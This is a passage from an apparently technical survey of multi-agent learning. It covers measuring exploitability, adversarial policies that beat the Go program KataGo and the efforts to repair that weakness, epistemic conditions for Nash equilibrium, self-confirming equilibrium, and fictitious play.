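The right-hand side is the true gain from deviating, and α cannot exceed it, so a trained adversary gives a lower bound on that gain. If the adversary gains more than luck in the test games could explain, the policies are not in equilibrium. If it gains nothing, there may be nothing to gain, or the adversary may have trained too briefly or with the wrong method.

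Timbers and colleagues measured how far the learned bound can fall below the true NashConv. In a simplified two-player no-limit poker game, they chose three very weak policies whose NashConv they could calculate by hand. They then compared their method, which combines learning with search, with local best response, an older method that looks a few moves ahead using a hand-written rule about poker. Values are in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game.

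| Frozen policy | True value | Learned adversary | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random actions | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Against the policy that always calls, the learned adversary found only 69 per cent of the available gain, while the older method found nearly all of it because its hand-written rule assumes an opponent who calls. Against random play, the learned adversary did better. Each method missed about a third of the gain against one of these opponents, though any competent player could beat both, so it makes sense to run several kinds of adversary and keep the highest result.

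Timbers and colleagues also argue for recording how much training the adversary needed. A program that always resigns at chess and a strong program that loses to one obscure line of play are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time, but the obscure line takes far more training to find.

### Adversaries against Go programs

The best-known use of this test is against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, and it chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained adversaries to beat it. In both training and test games, the adversaries could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, which an ordinary player cannot do, but they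 could not read its weights. On the board, they could only place stones or pass.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary in the same way against the corrected program. This adversary exploits KataGo's misjudgement of large groups of stones that form a ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the ring was captured.

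Go is a zero-sum game, so exploitability can be calculated directly from the win rate. If both sides play each colour equally often, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its games against any opponent. Against an opponent that wins 97.3 per cent of their games, KataGo's win rate is about 0.47 below that minimum, out of a possible 0.5. Matches between copies of KataGo could not have revealed this shortfall, because each copy wins half of them.

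Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was certain to have some weakness, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. But exploiting it took surprisingly little skill. The adversary needed about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Many researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors relations to fade at high levels of play. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games without a computer's help.

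### Attempts to repair the programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions like those the adversary exploited. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

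Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again after it had run for longer, along with two others. One trained KataGo and an adversary in turns for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each resulting system.

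| Repaired program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training in turns | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training in turns | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the repairs because they involve several different adversaries. The 91 per cent in the first row came from a new weakness, while the other results all relied on some variant of the ring.

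The repairs gave the programs some protection. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the work, notes in *Beyond the Board* that the adversary that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when the network used 65,536 visits. The adversary that won 81 per cent against the nine-round program won only 4 per cent once that program used 4,096 visits. Defending against any fixed adversary already takes little compute, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks take too much compute to find.

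Training in turns cycles in matching pennies, but here the repaired programs kept beating the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, so play did not return to its starting point. It did not reach an equilibrium in nine rounds either, because a new best response kept finding another variant. Each round of attack took far more resources than the defence that followed, which limited how many variants the program could learn from.

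Go players still describe the weakness as open in 2026. Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a hopeless beginner, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His account is not a controlled test, but it agrees with the earlier experiments, in which the Go player on Wang and colleagues' team also won after giving nine stones.

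In a more famous result from the same summer, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one in July (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). Losing an uneven game under a time limit doesn't show that a policy is exploitable in the even game.

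### Copied equilibria and off-path states

Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that meets only opponents that play as it does may seldom see certain positions, and so may never learn to judge them. An adversary can then steer the game into those positions. Situations that arise when all agents follow their policies are called on-path, and all others are off-path. Equilibrium depends on both, because whether an agent gains by deviating depends on what the other agents would do afterwards.

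In multi-agent imitation learning, a developer records expert agents that are already in equilibrium and trains new agents to copy them, which avoids having to specify rewards. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) examines when the copies are also in equilibrium. It uses the Nash gap, which is the largest gain any one agent could make by deviating, whereas NashConv sums the agents' gains. The paper proves that a perfect copy of the experts' behaviour has a Nash gap of zero if the experts visit every state. If they leave some states unvisited, a perfect copy of everything they did can have a gap that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the game.

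In a small example game, play starts in state A, where agent 1 can stay, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or cross permanently into state B, for no reward on that step. In B, agent 2 chooses at each step to block or yield. Blocking gives agent 1 nothing and agent 2 a reward of 0.5, while yielding gives agent 1 a reward of 1 and agent 2 nothing. The experts' policies are "stay" for agent 1 and "block" for agent 2. With γ = 0.99, staying earns agent 1 a return of 50 and crossing earns it 0, so these policies are an equilibrium.

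The recordings contain only state A, however long they are. An agent that copies agent 2 therefore has no data about B and may learn any behaviour there. If it learns to yield, agent 1 can earn 99 by crossing, a gain of 49. The copies then reproduce the recorded play exactly and earn what the experts earned, but they are far from equilibrium. In terms of mutual consistency, agent 1's copy stays in A because the expert agent 2 would have blocked it, but the copy of agent 2 would yield.

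*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with the first work, in 2024, to take the Nash gap as the objective, and with showing that recovering an equilibrium's returns closely resembles single-agent imitation. The harder problem, which is new to the multi-agent setting, is to imitate the experts so that no agent can gain by deviating from the learned policies.

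Occasional visits to a state don't remove the problem. Suppose accidents put the experts in B for one step in 10,000. If we measure error as the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, a copy that is wrong in B every time has an average error of only 0.0002. Bergerault and colleagues use a similar construction to show that an arbitrarily small average error can completely change another agent's best response. They also prove that computing even the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is PPAD-hard, like computing an equilibrium, even when the whole game is known.

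They obtain a useful guarantee when each expert's policy is best whatever the others do, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. With n agents and an average copying error of ε in the states that the experts visit, the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)². For two agents, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40, while the largest gap possible with rewards between −1 and 1 is 200. Without such dominant policies, the bound has an extra term for how far best responses shift when the other agents change their policies slightly, and in the worst case this term makes the bound uninformative.

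For a copy to be safe, the experts do not have to visit every state. A Nash equilibrium concerns deviations by one agent at a time, so it is enough to know how the others behave in the states that a single agent could lead them to by deviating. In the example, that means knowing what agent 2 does in B. Recordings of play without deviations cannot show this, so a tester needs the policies themselves or a run in which an agent deliberately deviates. The same gap in the data can mislead the agents, whose beliefs may fit everything they observe but be wrong about what happens in states that play does not reach. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

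## What agents must believe about one another

An agent that cannot see the other agents' policies can still try to infer them. If it knows the game and knows that the others respond optimally to their beliefs, it can rule out some of their possible actions. Game theorists have studied how much agents can infer this way, and what else they would have to know for a Nash equilibrium to follow. In this literature, an agent is rational if its action is a best response to its belief, whether or not the belief is true.

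### Reasoning from rationality alone

Bernheim and Pearce, in separate 1984 papers, examined what follows if all agents are rational, all believe that the others are rational, all believe that the others believe this, and so on without end. The actions that fit these assumptions are called "rationalizable". Repeated deletion finds them. The first round removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. Some of the remaining actions may be best responses only to beliefs that involve deleted actions, so the next round removes those, and the process continues until there is nothing left to remove.

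In the following game, the procedure leaves one action for each agent.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Bottom earns agent 1 more than Top in both columns, so agent 1 can rule out Top. Right earns agent 2 nothing unless agent 1 plays Top, so agent 2 can rule out Right if it believes agent 1 won't play Top. This leaves Bottom and Left as the game's only equilibrium, which the agents can reach by reasoning alone.

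In battle of the sexes, the procedure deletes nothing, because either event is a best response for an agent that is confident enough of meeting the other there. All four outcomes are therefore rationalizable. Suppose agent 1 goes to the opera, its favourite, because it expects agent 2 to come too. It can justify this expectation by supposing that agent 2 expects agent 1 at the opera, because agent 2 thinks agent 1 expects agent 2 there, and so on. Agent 2 goes to the football because of a similar chain of beliefs. Both agents are rational, and neither doubts the other's rationality at any level, but they lack mutual consistency, so each ends up alone at its favourite event and earns nothing.

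### When two agents know each other's expectations

Aumann and Brandenburger looked for the least that agents must know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. They first observe that it is enough for every agent to be rational, know its own rewards and know what the others have chosen. This follows directly from the definition, but it requires agents to know surprisingly little about each other's thinking. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing otherwise. Both choose D, and each knows that the other does. Agent 1 thinks there is an even chance that agent 2 considers C and D equally likely from agent 1. In that case agent 2 would be choosing D by mistake, since C would earn it 1 on average and D only 0.5. The pair (D, D) is still an equilibrium, even though agent 1 is unsure whether agent 2 is rational.

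Agents seldom know each other's choices in advance, so the main theorems concern conjectures, the probabilities each agent assigns to the others' actions. An agent "knows" something here if it assigns it probability 1. Something is mutual knowledge if every agent knows it, and common knowledge if every agent also knows that every agent knows it, and so on without end. The theorem for two agents is that if their reward functions, rationality and conjectures are all mutual knowledge, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

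To prove this, let b₁ be agent 1's conjecture about agent 2, and b₂ agent 2's conjecture about agent 1. If b₂ gives an action a₁ positive probability, then a₁ must be a best response to b₁, because agent 2 is certain of agent 1's rationality, rewards and conjecture. In the same way, every action that b₁ gives positive probability is a best response to b₂. We can therefore treat b₂ as a mixed policy for agent 1 and b₁ as a mixed policy for agent 2. Each policy uses only best responses to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

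The unlucky pair in battle of the sexes did not meet these conditions. Agent 1 was sure that agent 2 would come to the opera. If agent 2 had known this, it would have expected agent 1 to go to the opera and gone there too.

However, agents that know each other's conjectures may still choose different events. Suppose they both know that agent 1 gives probability 1/3 to agent 2 being at the opera, and that agent 2 gives probability 2/3 to agent 1 being there. These conjectures form the game's mixed equilibrium, so each agent expects the same reward from either event. Both can therefore rationally go to their favourites, which earns them nothing and is not an equilibrium. Agents that actually randomise can do better if they also know each other's probabilities. The simple observation about known choices then applies to their mixed policies, which must form an equilibrium.

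One agent can know what another expects, though this may seem an odd assumption. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what the statistics are. She therefore knows the salesman's conjecture about her, although he may not know that she does.

The conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, since agents with false beliefs can still reach one by accident, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If any condition is dropped, however, the others no longer guarantee equilibrium. For example, agents who are rational but do not know this about each other may fail to reach one. Tan and Werlang had earlier assumed common knowledge of all three items, and many economists had thought that equilibrium depended on common knowledge of some kind.

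The requirements can be loosened a little further. Each agent must be certain that the other is rational but need not be rational itself, because the proof depends on what agent 2 thinks agent 1 might do, not on what agent 1 does. Later work also relaxes the assumption that agents know exactly what they do and don't know.

### Why a third agent needs stronger conditions

With three agents, two may disagree about the third, but equilibrium can fail even when they agree. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, agents 1 and 2 play matching pennies while agent 3 decides whether to bet on the result. Betting earns agent 3 a reward of 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, while declining earns it 2. The bet does not affect the other two. In the only Nash equilibrium, agents 1 and 2 each show Heads half the time, so a bet would earn 1.5 on average and agent 3 declines.

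Now suppose agent 3 has this conjecture:

| Agent 3's conjecture | Agent 2: Heads | Agent 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Heads** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Agent 1: Tails** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Agent 3 expects each of the other two agents to show Heads half the time, as they expect of each other. But it thinks their coins will match with probability 3/4, which makes a bet worth 2.25, so it bets. The others correctly expect this. All three agents are rational, their predictions about each individual agent agree, and all of this can be common knowledge. Yet two fair coins and a bet are not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 3 treats the two coins as correlated, while agents in a Nash equilibrium act independently.

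The theorem for three or more agents excludes such cases by adding two conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the agents must have a common prior, which means that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. As before, the reward functions and the agents' rationality must be mutual knowledge. For any given agent, all the others then hold the same conjecture about it, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

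In the betting example, if all three agents had started from the same probabilities and agent 3's conjecture were common knowledge, the correlation would have to appear in the other agents' beliefs too. Agent 1, when showing Heads, would expect Heads from agent 2 with probability 3/4. But agent 1's conjecture is 1/2 whichever side it shows, so the three conjectures cannot come from a common prior and also be common knowledge. Mutual knowledge would not be enough to rule them out, because Aumann and Brandenburger derive the same conjectures from a common prior in a larger model, where all the agents know the conjectures but this is not common knowledge, and agent 3 still bets.

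The common prior is the hardest of these conditions to defend. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls it controversial, since it excludes agents who start with different opinions. Agents might come to share beliefs by learning from the same experience, but *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2001) finds that justifying Nash equilibrium this way, without a common prior, requires other restrictive assumptions.

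Aumann and Brandenburger also prove a version without a common prior. It instead assumes that the agents agree about each other and that each regards the others' actions as independent. Mutual knowledge is then enough. They find independence dubious as an assumption about beliefs. For example, two trained agents may draw their random numbers separately, but a third agent that doesn't know which of two conventions they learned together should still expect their actions to be correlated.

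### Reasoning towards correct beliefs

The theorems assume that agents already know each other's conjectures, and leave open how they came to know them. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asks whether agents could gain this knowledge by reasoning. He assumes that each agent knows that the others are rational and that their beliefs will turn out to be correct, but not what those beliefs are. He proves that, for any number of agents greater than one, these assumptions contradict each other in some games.

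In battle of the sexes, agent 1 can reason that agent 2 will correctly predict whatever agent 1 does and respond to it. Agent 1 should therefore go to the opera, since agent 2 will follow. But agent 2 can reason the same way and go to the football. Both predictions are then wrong, although each agent assumed the other would predict correctly.

The contradiction does not depend on having several equilibria. In the game with Top and Bottom, agent 1 can reason that a correct agent 2 will answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left. Agent 1 then picks Top, which would earn it a reward of 3, over Bottom, which would earn it 2. But if agent 1 correctly expects Right, Bottom would earn it 4, so Top is not a best response to its own belief. The contradiction disappears when each agent has an action that is strictly best whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and also in two-agent zero-sum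 games. In zero-sum games, choosing a policy on the assumption that the opponent will respond optimally to it is the same as maximizing one's worst-case return, and the resulting policies form an equilibrium.

Ismail's contradiction depends on how the agents use the assumption that beliefs are correct. Each of Ismail's agents supposes that the other's belief would match whatever it chose, as if it moved first and the other agent watched. In a Nash equilibrium, an agent that considers switching takes the other's policy as fixed. Agent 2's belief can be correct about what agent 1 actually does without being correct about what agent 1 might have done instead. This second reading produces no contradiction, and Aumann and Brandenburger show that for every Nash equilibrium there is a set of beliefs that meets their conditions. Ismail's result therefore does not rule out rational agents with correct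 beliefs, but it does show that telling agents everyone will be right cannot replace information about what the others will do.

### Beliefs that fit everything an agent has seen

Most learning agents get this information from experience, which covers only what happened. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define self-confirming equilibrium for this case. Each agent's policy is a best response to its belief, but the belief has to be correct only on-path. Every Nash equilibrium meets this definition, and so do some joint policies that rest on false off-path beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine point out that agents' false beliefs may differ and that repeating the game will never correct them.

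What an agent can get wrong depends on what it observes. Battigalli and Bordoli (2022), in *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium*, call a belief "confirmed" if an agent that holds it correctly predicts its own observations. Under this broader definition, an agent can even be wrong about something that happens in every round, as in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
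| **In** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Agent 2 earns more from Left in both rows, so the only Nash equilibrium is In and Left. Suppose agent 1 sees only its own reward, as many reinforcement learners do. While it plays Out, it receives 1 whatever agent 2 does, so its rewards are consistent with any belief about agent 2. Koessler and Pahlke (2025) describe the same effect of coarse feedback in larger populations. If agent 1 thinks Left has a probability below 1/3, it expects less than 1 from In, so it plays Out forever. If it could see agent 2's action, it would soon learn that agent 2 always plays Left.

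Battigalli (2026) concludes in *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria* that learning leads to Nash equilibrium only if the agents can observe enough, and otherwise to self-confirming equilibrium.

Computer scientists studying multi-agent learning arrived at a closely related concept, conjectural equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its expectations and those expectations come true. Wellman and Hu (1998) simulated a market in which one trader learned a model of how the others would respond to its trades. The market reliably reached a conjectural equilibrium, but which one it reached depended heavily on the trader's initial beliefs. In some of these equilibria, the trader did worse than it would have done without modeling the others.

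### An outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces

A self-confirming equilibrium can produce behaviour that is impossible in any Nash equilibrium, even when every agent sees all the moves that the others make. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss a three-agent game devised by Fudenberg and Kreps. Agent 1 either continues or stops. If it continues, agent 2 either continues or stops. If both continue, the game ends. If either stops, agent 3 chooses Left or Right without knowing which of them stopped. With simple numbers for the rewards, the game looks like this:

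| Course of play | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| One stops, agent 3 chooses Left | 3 | 0 |
| One stops, agent 3 chooses Right | 0 | 3 |

Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 3 would choose Right, and agent 2 believes that agent 3 would choose Left. Each then expects to earn nothing by stopping, so both continue. Agent 3 never moves, so neither agent sees evidence against its belief.

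At least one of the two beliefs is wrong, and no policy for agent 3 would make continuing a best response for both agents. Let r be the actual probability that agent 3 would choose Left. Agent 1 would earn 3r on average by stopping, which is more than 1 if r is above 1/3. Agent 2 would earn 3(1 − r), which is more than 1 if r is below 2/3. Every value of r meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one agent would gain by stopping. NashConv is therefore never below 1, and it is exactly 1 when r is 1/2, since each agent would then gain 0.5.

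Knowing agent 3's rewards could break this deadlock. Dekel and colleagues define a stricter concept, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, in which agents also use what they know about each other's rewards to predict off-path behaviour. If agents 1 and 2 know that agent 3 prefers Right regardless of who stopped, agent 2 will stop. If they know that it always prefers Left, agent 1 will stop. But if agent 3's preference depends on who stopped, agents 1 and 2 may disagree about which of them it would believe had stopped, and both may still continue.

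### When the two kinds of equilibrium coincide

In games where all agents move at once and then see each other's actions, self-confirming and Nash equilibrium are the same, because there are no off-path situations to be wrong about. In two-agent games that unfold over several moves, a self-confirming equilibrium still has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium if each agent observes the whole course of play and has a single belief about the other. Replacing each agent's policy with the one the other agent believes it has produces such a Nash equilibrium. Both beliefs are correct on-path, so play and returns do not change. Each agent was already earning the most it could against the policy it believed in, and the other agent now has that policy, so neither can gain by changing its own.

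The original policies may still not be a Nash equilibrium. *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a peasant who can eat her corn, for a reward of 1, or plant it and let a dictator tax the harvest. If she plants, she loses everything under a high tax, but under a low tax she earns 3 and the dictator earns 1. Suppose the dictator must announce the tax first, always announces a high one, and believes that the peasant would eat the corn under a low tax too. She eats it every year, and he earns nothing. These policies would be a Nash equilibrium if the peasant would eat the corn whatever the tax. But she would plant under a low tax, so the dictator is giving up a reward of 1 every year.

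With three or more agents, even the outcome may differ from that of any Nash equilibrium. Lecture slides titled *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)* list three possible reasons, two of which concern beliefs about other agents' actions. Two agents may have conflicting beliefs about a third, as in the stopping game, or an agent may believe that the others' off-path actions are correlated. As an example of correlated beliefs, suppose agent 1 can take a safe reward of 1 or choose one of three bets on agents 2 and 3, who each pick Left or Right only if agent 1 bets. One bet earns 4 if they pick different sides, another earns 1.9 if both pick Left, and the last earns 1.9 if both pick Right. If agent 1 is sure that they will pick the same side but thinks either side is equally likely, it values the bets at 0, 0.95 and 0.95, so it takes the safe reward. But if agents 2 and 3 choose independently,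 at least one bet is worth more than 1, whatever probabilities they use.

The remaining reason can also arise with two agents. An agent that mixes between two actions may justify each with a different belief. Suppose that in the game with In and Out, agent 2 now moves only after In, and many copies of agent 1 play against opponents that always choose Left. Some copies have tried In and keep earning 3, while others have never tried it, expect Right, and keep earning 1 from Out. No copy sees anything that contradicts its belief. But no Nash equilibrium produces this mixture, because the copies would all have to hold the same belief, and an agent that expected 3 from In would not choose Out for 1.

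For games with more agents, Fudenberg and Levine proposed conditions under which the outcome must again be a Nash outcome, but one of their theorems was false. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample and corrects the theorem with a stronger restriction on beliefs. The most useful consequence still holds. If each agent has a single belief and treats the others as independent, self-confirming equilibria have Nash outcomes in games with "observed deviators", where the agents can always tell who departed from the expected course of play. The stopping game is not in this class because agent 3 can't tell who stopped.

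### Learners that explore little

An agent can correct a false off-path belief only if some agent leaves the path. Fudenberg and Levine compare the problem to a gambler choosing between slot machines, who may give up on the better one after a few unlucky pulls and never learn that it was better. In the stopping game, suppose agent 3 would choose Left and Right with equal probability, and agents 1 and 2 each try stopping three times early in training. Agent 1 has a 1/8 chance of seeing Right every time, and agent 2 has the same chance of seeing Left every time. If both happen and the agents then stop exploring, they will continue forever, although each would earn 1.5 on average by stopping.

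Early exploration can also mislead an agent because its opponents are still learning. In the simultaneous game with In and Out, suppose agent 1 uses Q-learning and tried In while agent 2 was still playing Right, so it now values In at 0 and Out at 1. Agent 2 has since switched to Left. If agent 1 picks an action at random in 1 per cent of rounds, it tries In about once every 200 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs four tries to raise its estimate for In above 1, which takes about 800 rounds.

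Many training schedules reduce exploration over time, which can make the correction far slower. Suppose agent 1 instead explores with probability 1/t in round t, and agent 2 switches to Left in round 10,000. The expected number of further tries reaches four only around round 30 million. A developer watching the rewards would see a steady reward of 1 and might reasonably conclude that training had converged.

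Situations several deviations away from normal play are even harder to learn about. If each deviation happens with probability 0.01, a situation that requires three in the same episode arises about once in a million episodes. Agents that weight future rewards heavily have good reason to experiment with single deviations, since they can benefit from what they learn for a long time. But even these agents can keep false beliefs about what happens two or more deviations away from normal play.

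More data from ordinary play does not help with any of this. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, note that if agents could observe their opponents' complete strategies after each round, including what they would have done in situations that did not arise, fairly simple learning rules would guarantee that learning settles only at equilibria. Agents in training rarely see these complete strategies, but their developer often can. The developer can also start some training episodes in off-path states, as KataGo's developers did.

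## Training against mixtures of earlier policies

In the matching-pennies retraining cycle, each agent responds only to its opponent's latest policy, yet over a full cycle both agents show each side half the time, which matches the equilibrium policy. Several training methods use this average by training an agent against a mixture of its opponent's current and earlier policies. A mixture of many policies changes only slightly when the opponent adds one more, so an agent's belief about it stays nearly correct for longer.

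### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest of these methods, fictitious play, in 1951. In every round, each agent counts how often its opponent has taken each action. It treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed policy and plays a best response to that policy.

Suppose both agents in matching pennies start with Heads, and an agent with two equally good actions repeats its last one. In round 2, agent 1 has seen only Heads and wants to match, so it shows Heads again. Agent 2 wants to differ and switches to Tails. Agent 2's record is now one Heads and one Tails, which makes agent 1 indifferent, so it repeats Heads in round 3. After that round, agent 2's record is one Heads and two Tails, and agent 1 switches to Tails. Play continues like this:

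| Rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's Heads so far | Agent 2's Heads so far | NashConv of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 4–7 | Tails | Tails | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0.43 |
| 8–13 | Tails | Heads | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0.31 |
| 14–21 | Heads | Heads | 11 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 0.24 |
| 22–31 | Heads | Tails | 21 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 0.19 |

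The agents pass through the same four pairs as in the retraining cycle, but they stay longer at each one. Their average policies approach the equilibrium, and after 9,901 rounds the NashConv of the averages is about 0.01. Their current policies never approach it, because each agent shows one side with certainty in every round, which keeps the NashConv of the current pair at 1. A developer who uses fictitious play must therefore deploy the average policy rather than the latest one.

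A short calculation explains why the averages improve. Let x and y be the agents' average policies after t rounds of a zero-sum game, and let U be agent 1's return. Let a be agent 1's best response to y, and b agent 2's best response to x. The NashConv of the averages is then

V = U(a, y) − U(x, b)

If play runs continuously, then in a short time dt, x moves a fraction dt/t of the way towards a, and y moves the same fraction towards b. The first term of V changes by (dt/t)[U(a, b) − U(a, y)] and the second by (dt/t)[U(a, b) − U(x, b)]. U(a, b) cancels when we subtract, because agent 2 loses whatever agent 1 gains when a is played against b. This leaves −(dt/t)V, so V shrinks in proportion to 1/t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Harris with proving this rate in 1998.

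With separate rounds, agents overshoot. In the table, the number of rounds multiplied by NashConv is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. This product stays constant during each stage until the last round, when one agent switches a round too late and the product rises by 1. NashConv still goes to zero because the switches become rarer, but it shrinks like 1/√t instead of 1/t.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-agent zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Her proof guarantees only a very slow rate, t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the agents have m and n actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that convergence is always at least as fast as 1/√t. Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example works only if ties are always broken in the most harmful way.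 Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, removed that condition with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round and the rate is no better than t^(−1/3).

There is no limit to how slow the method can be. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct a zero-sum game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which NashConv shrinks like t^(−1/k). They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly embed the current game in a larger one, whose extra actions make play run through ever longer stretches of the smaller game. The game for k = 8 has 76 actions per agent, and halving its NashConv takes about 256 times as many rounds. These games are artificial, but they rule out any general guarantee about training time.

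### Averages that never settle

Outside zero-sum games, the cancellation fails, and convergence can fail too. Lloyd Shapley gave the standard counterexample in 1964. In the version below, agent 1 is rewarded for choosing the same letter as agent 2, while agent 2 is rewarded for choosing the letter after agent 1's, with A following C.

| Shapley's game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
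| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses each letter with probability 1/3. If both agents start at A and repeat their last action when tied, fictitious play cycles through (A, A), (A, B), (B, B), (B, C), (C, C) and (C, A). The first seven stages last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. In matching pennies each stage is two rounds longer than the one before, but here each stage eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Each stage therefore makes up about a third of the history when it ends, which is enough to keep the averages oscillating. Whenever agent 1 switches away from a letter, that letter accounts for about 59 per cent of the agent's past choices. The NashConv of the averages at these switches settles near 0.28 instead of falling to zero.

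In every round one of the agents earns 1, so their combined return is 1, higher than the 2/3 they earn at the equilibrium.

Fictitious play converges in some games that are not zero-sum. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* lists potential games and, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, two-agent games in which each agent has two actions. In a potential game, a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own action. Games in which all agents receive identical payoffs are one example.

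Even then, converging averages may describe the agents' behaviour badly. Suppose that in battle of the sexes agent 1 starts at the opera and agent 2 at the football, and each then responds to the other's record of past choices. Because the game is symmetric, agent 1's share of opera visits always equals agent 2's share of football visits, so the agents always switch at the same time and never meet. Their averages converge to the mixed equilibrium, which would earn each agent 2/3 if they randomised independently, but their choices are perfectly correlated and earn them nothing in any round.

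### Neural fictitious self-play

In a game of several moves, averaging policies takes some care. Suppose one old poker policy always stays in after the first bet and then bluffs, while another always folds at the first bet but would check if it ever got further. An agent that picks one of the two at random before each game reaches the later situation only with the bluffing policy, so it always bluffs there. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would wrongly give 1/2. The correct average weights each policy by how often it reaches the situation:

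σ(s, a) ∝ λ₁ x₁(s) π₁(s, a) + λ₂ x₂(s) π₂(s, a)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the policies' shares in the mixture, and x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the probabilities that each policy's own choices lead to situation s.

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, combined this kind of averaging with deep learning. In their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), each agent has two neural networks. One learns a best response by Q-learning from a memory of recent play. The other learns the agent's average policy by imitating the first network's past actions. Those actions come from whole games, so each situation appears in the data as often as the old policies reached it, and no separate weighting is needed.

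The imitation memory must represent the agent's whole history but can hold only part of it. NFSP uses reservoir sampling, which replaces stored actions at random so that every past action is equally likely to remain in memory. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent actions instead, training diverged.

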